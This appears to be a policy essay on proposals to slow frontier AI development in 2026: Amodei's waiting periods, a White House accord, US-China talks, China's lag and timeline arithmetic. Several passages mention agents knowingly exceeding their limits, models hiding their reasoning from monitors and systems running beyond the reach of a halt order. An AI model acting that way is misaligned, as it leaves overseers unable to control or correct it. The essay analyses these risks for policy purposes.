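Amodei took up that phrase on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. To gain a year or two more for safety work, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace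 within nine hours.

The first joint agreement was much weaker. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports. Better controls could make the companies safer, but the accord doesn't require them to develop AI more slowly.

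Two weeks later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, and for developers to isolate the most advanced models from outside networks at first. LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Even if he is right, containment standards would be a sensible response, since they exist to prevent such failures. But they would slow AI development only if meeting them took time.

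Amodei's November essay comes closer to a speed limit. He wants Congress to restrict self-improvement that happens without people and to pace the most capable models deliberately, for example by forbidding companies to train or deploy models above a given level of ability without matching safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the outlet's article, describes two waiting periods:

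- For the first 14 days after training a model, a company could not use it for research meant to increase AI's abilities.
- For roughly 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Regulators could extend this period considerably, and safety work would get limited exceptions.

Altman and Brockman replied the same day, proposing a flexible cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show adequate protection against the risks at one level before moving to the next, starting with people's ability to see and understand what a model is doing. They did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

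OpenAI suggests tracking models' capabilities by their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also seems a poor basis for a cap because it mostly reflects what a model learned in pre-training and misses much of what reasoning models gain later.

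### Whether rivals could slow down together

One argument that a slowdown is feasible is that few organizations would have to take part. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips from very few manufacturers. The largest training runs use too much electricity to hide easily. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to verify agreements on the pace of AI, oversee data centers that do automated research, and develop the means to pause particular research workloads. They cite proposals such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) on verifying international agreements and on whether countries should deter others from scaling up automated research.

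A slowdown would be harder to verify for automated research than for large training runs. Millions of artificial researchers could run on the chips that now serve customers, and an inspector who measured only a building's power use could not tell the difference. Someone would have to check what the chips were doing, which is a good reason to place evaluators inside the companies.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that a slowdown would last. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company most willing to talk about slowing down had therefore decided that it could not promise to do so alone. Its six-week delay in November is consistent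 with that decision, because a short delay gives up little of a company's lead.

Companies might also break the law by slowing down together, since an agreement among competitors to hold back products can count as collusion. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law imposing the same limits on everyone would remove this legal risk and reduce the fear of falling behind, but it would need political support. In late September President Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

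Trump has since softened his tone. After meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said superintelligence "may be too super" and announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

US-China talks have so far covered accidents and war, not the pace of AI development. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). As of 17 November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).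 At their summit in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the summit began, the US had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

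Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the current US-China relationship allows. He explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An incident channel could still make later agreements easier, because each government would need a way to learn about serious incidents at its own companies before it could use the channel.

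### Whether the US could slow down without China

A slowdown might not need China's agreement, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy similar training data later at lower prices.

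If American progress ran at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese would gain six months and erase nearly all of the American lead. But as they caught up, they would benefit less from following the leaders and would have to make more of the discoveries themselves to keep that pace. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the US lead substantially, but probably not eliminate it. If American companies kept developing at full speed and delayed only the release of their models, the real gap might even grow.

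This is a reasonable argument for a moderate slowdown but a much weaker one for a complete stop, because Chinese companies would eventually reach the American level and could then move ahead, however slowly. Theft would also weaken the argument, because a Chinese company that stole the weights of an unreleased American model would not have to wait for its release.

Open models pose a similar problem because they trail the best closed models by about four months. If the leading companies stopped for a year, anyone could probably download something as capable as their last public models well before the year ended. After that, the developers of open models would have less to copy, but a rule aimed at the few largest companies would not stop other people from doing AI research with the models already released.

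### What a slowdown would cost

Slower progress would also delay AI's benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and new technologies by years or decades. If a cure arrived in 2032 instead of 2030, some people who would have benefited from it would die before then.

One way to weigh the benefits lost to a delay against the risk is to count each of the next hundred years of benefits equally and assume that a permanent loss of control would destroy all of them. A one-year delay then gives up 1% of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a permanent loss of control by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks that chance is below 1% would reject the delay, while someone who puts it at 15% would accept a delay that removed a tenth of the risk, or 1.5 percentage points.

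That calculation leaves out the lasting damage a slowdown itself could do. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow research at every company except one it favors. The favored company might then gain enough advantage to escape outside checks, which is one of the dangers a slowdown is supposed to reduce. Published criteria, the same rules for every company above a threshold, and court review would make such abuse harder.

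Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which market leaders write rules that protect them from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made this charge in 2025, and critics had more to cite this October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas AI regulation is being debated openly before a wary public. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would let regulators decide which companies those are. Until they do, small companies and developers of open models can't know whether the rules would cover them.

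AI companies may also have financial reasons to slow down, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. A slowdown would then be easier to achieve, though the companies' warnings would be less impartial. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although other news that day may have helped.

### What one or two years would change

Suppose that, at full speed, AI would take over all AI research in July 2028. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating example, progress reaches ten times today's pace 17 months later. The last column of the table gives the average pace, compared with full speed, that would produce each delay if the slowdown began in December 2026.

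| Delay | AI does all AI research | Tenfold pace | Average pace until AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | July 2028 | December 2029 | 100% |
| One year | July 2029 | December 2030 | 61% |
| Two years | July 2030 | December 2031 | 44% |

With a one-year delay, research would still reach the tenfold pace just within 2030, while a two-year delay would push that well past 2030. If AI would otherwise take over the research in July 2027, as some forecasters now think possible, delaying that by even one year would require immediately slowing research to about 37% of its normal pace.

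A forecast also covers a range of dates, so a slowdown could make a milestone less likely by 2030 without ruling it out. Suppose that without a slowdown, the chance that AI takes over all AI research is 50% by the end of 2028, 62% by the end of 2029 and 70% by the end of 2030. A one-year delay would lower the chance for 2030 to 62%, and a two-year delay would lower it to 50%. If AI still reached the milestone by then, research would be less likely to have had time to accelerate much afterwards.

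A one-time cut in computing power would gain little time. If effective compute grows 15x a year, halving it sets developers back by only about three months, and a full year's delay would require giving up 14 of every 15 chips. The true delay would be longer, because fewer chips would also mean fewer experiments, but a policy meant to gain years would have to limit the growth of compute, not just the starting level.

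Amodei's waiting periods would matter most after AI had taken over the research. In the accelerating example, software quality doubles faster and faster until the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If each doubling needed a new model and a 90-day wait, none could take less than three months, and all nine would take about 29 months instead of 17. The pace would level off at about 1.5 times today's. Companies could weaken the rule by making each new model a bigger improvement, so regulators would also need to limit how much a model may improve on the last one.

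This extra time makes people safer only if they use it well. Suppose the work needed to control automated researchers would take 36 months with today's staff. Without a delay, developers have 19 months until July 2028. A one-year delay gives them 31 months, which is enough only if they also add about a fifth more staff. A two-year delay gives them 43 months, which is enough with today's staff. The staffing figure assumes that adding people speeds up the work proportionally, which is unlikely for problems that depend on a few new ideas.

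A slowdown would be most useful for work that fails when rushed. Developers would need to find out why agents knowingly exceeded their limits in 2026, fix the training responsible, and let outsiders check the fixes. They would also need monitors that work even when a model hides its reasoning. Governments would need reporting rules, inspectors with access to internal models, and tested plans for shutting down a data center. Some of this research requires studying capable models, so a total halt could waste part of the time it gained. Amodei's exceptions for safety work make sense for that reason, but a company could easily label capability research as safety work.

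### When slowing down would no longer be possible

Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close", because progress would move faster than ordinary policymaking. At ten times today's pace, AI would make 20 months of progress during a 60-day review. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance on the rules and on who may order a halt.

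Rapid AI progress alone would not rule out a deliberate slowdown, since officials with the authority and a plan could shut down a data center within a day. The option would be gone once an order to stop could no longer reach every system able to continue AI research without people. That could happen if such a system were running on computers that no cooperating government could find, or if the officials who would have to give the order trusted the system's advice too much to give it.

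Better algorithms would bring that moment closer even if no AI system misbehaved. If they keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years and about 1,100 in four. A slowdown that limited chips but not research on algorithms would become harder to enforce every year, until training took few enough chips to hide.
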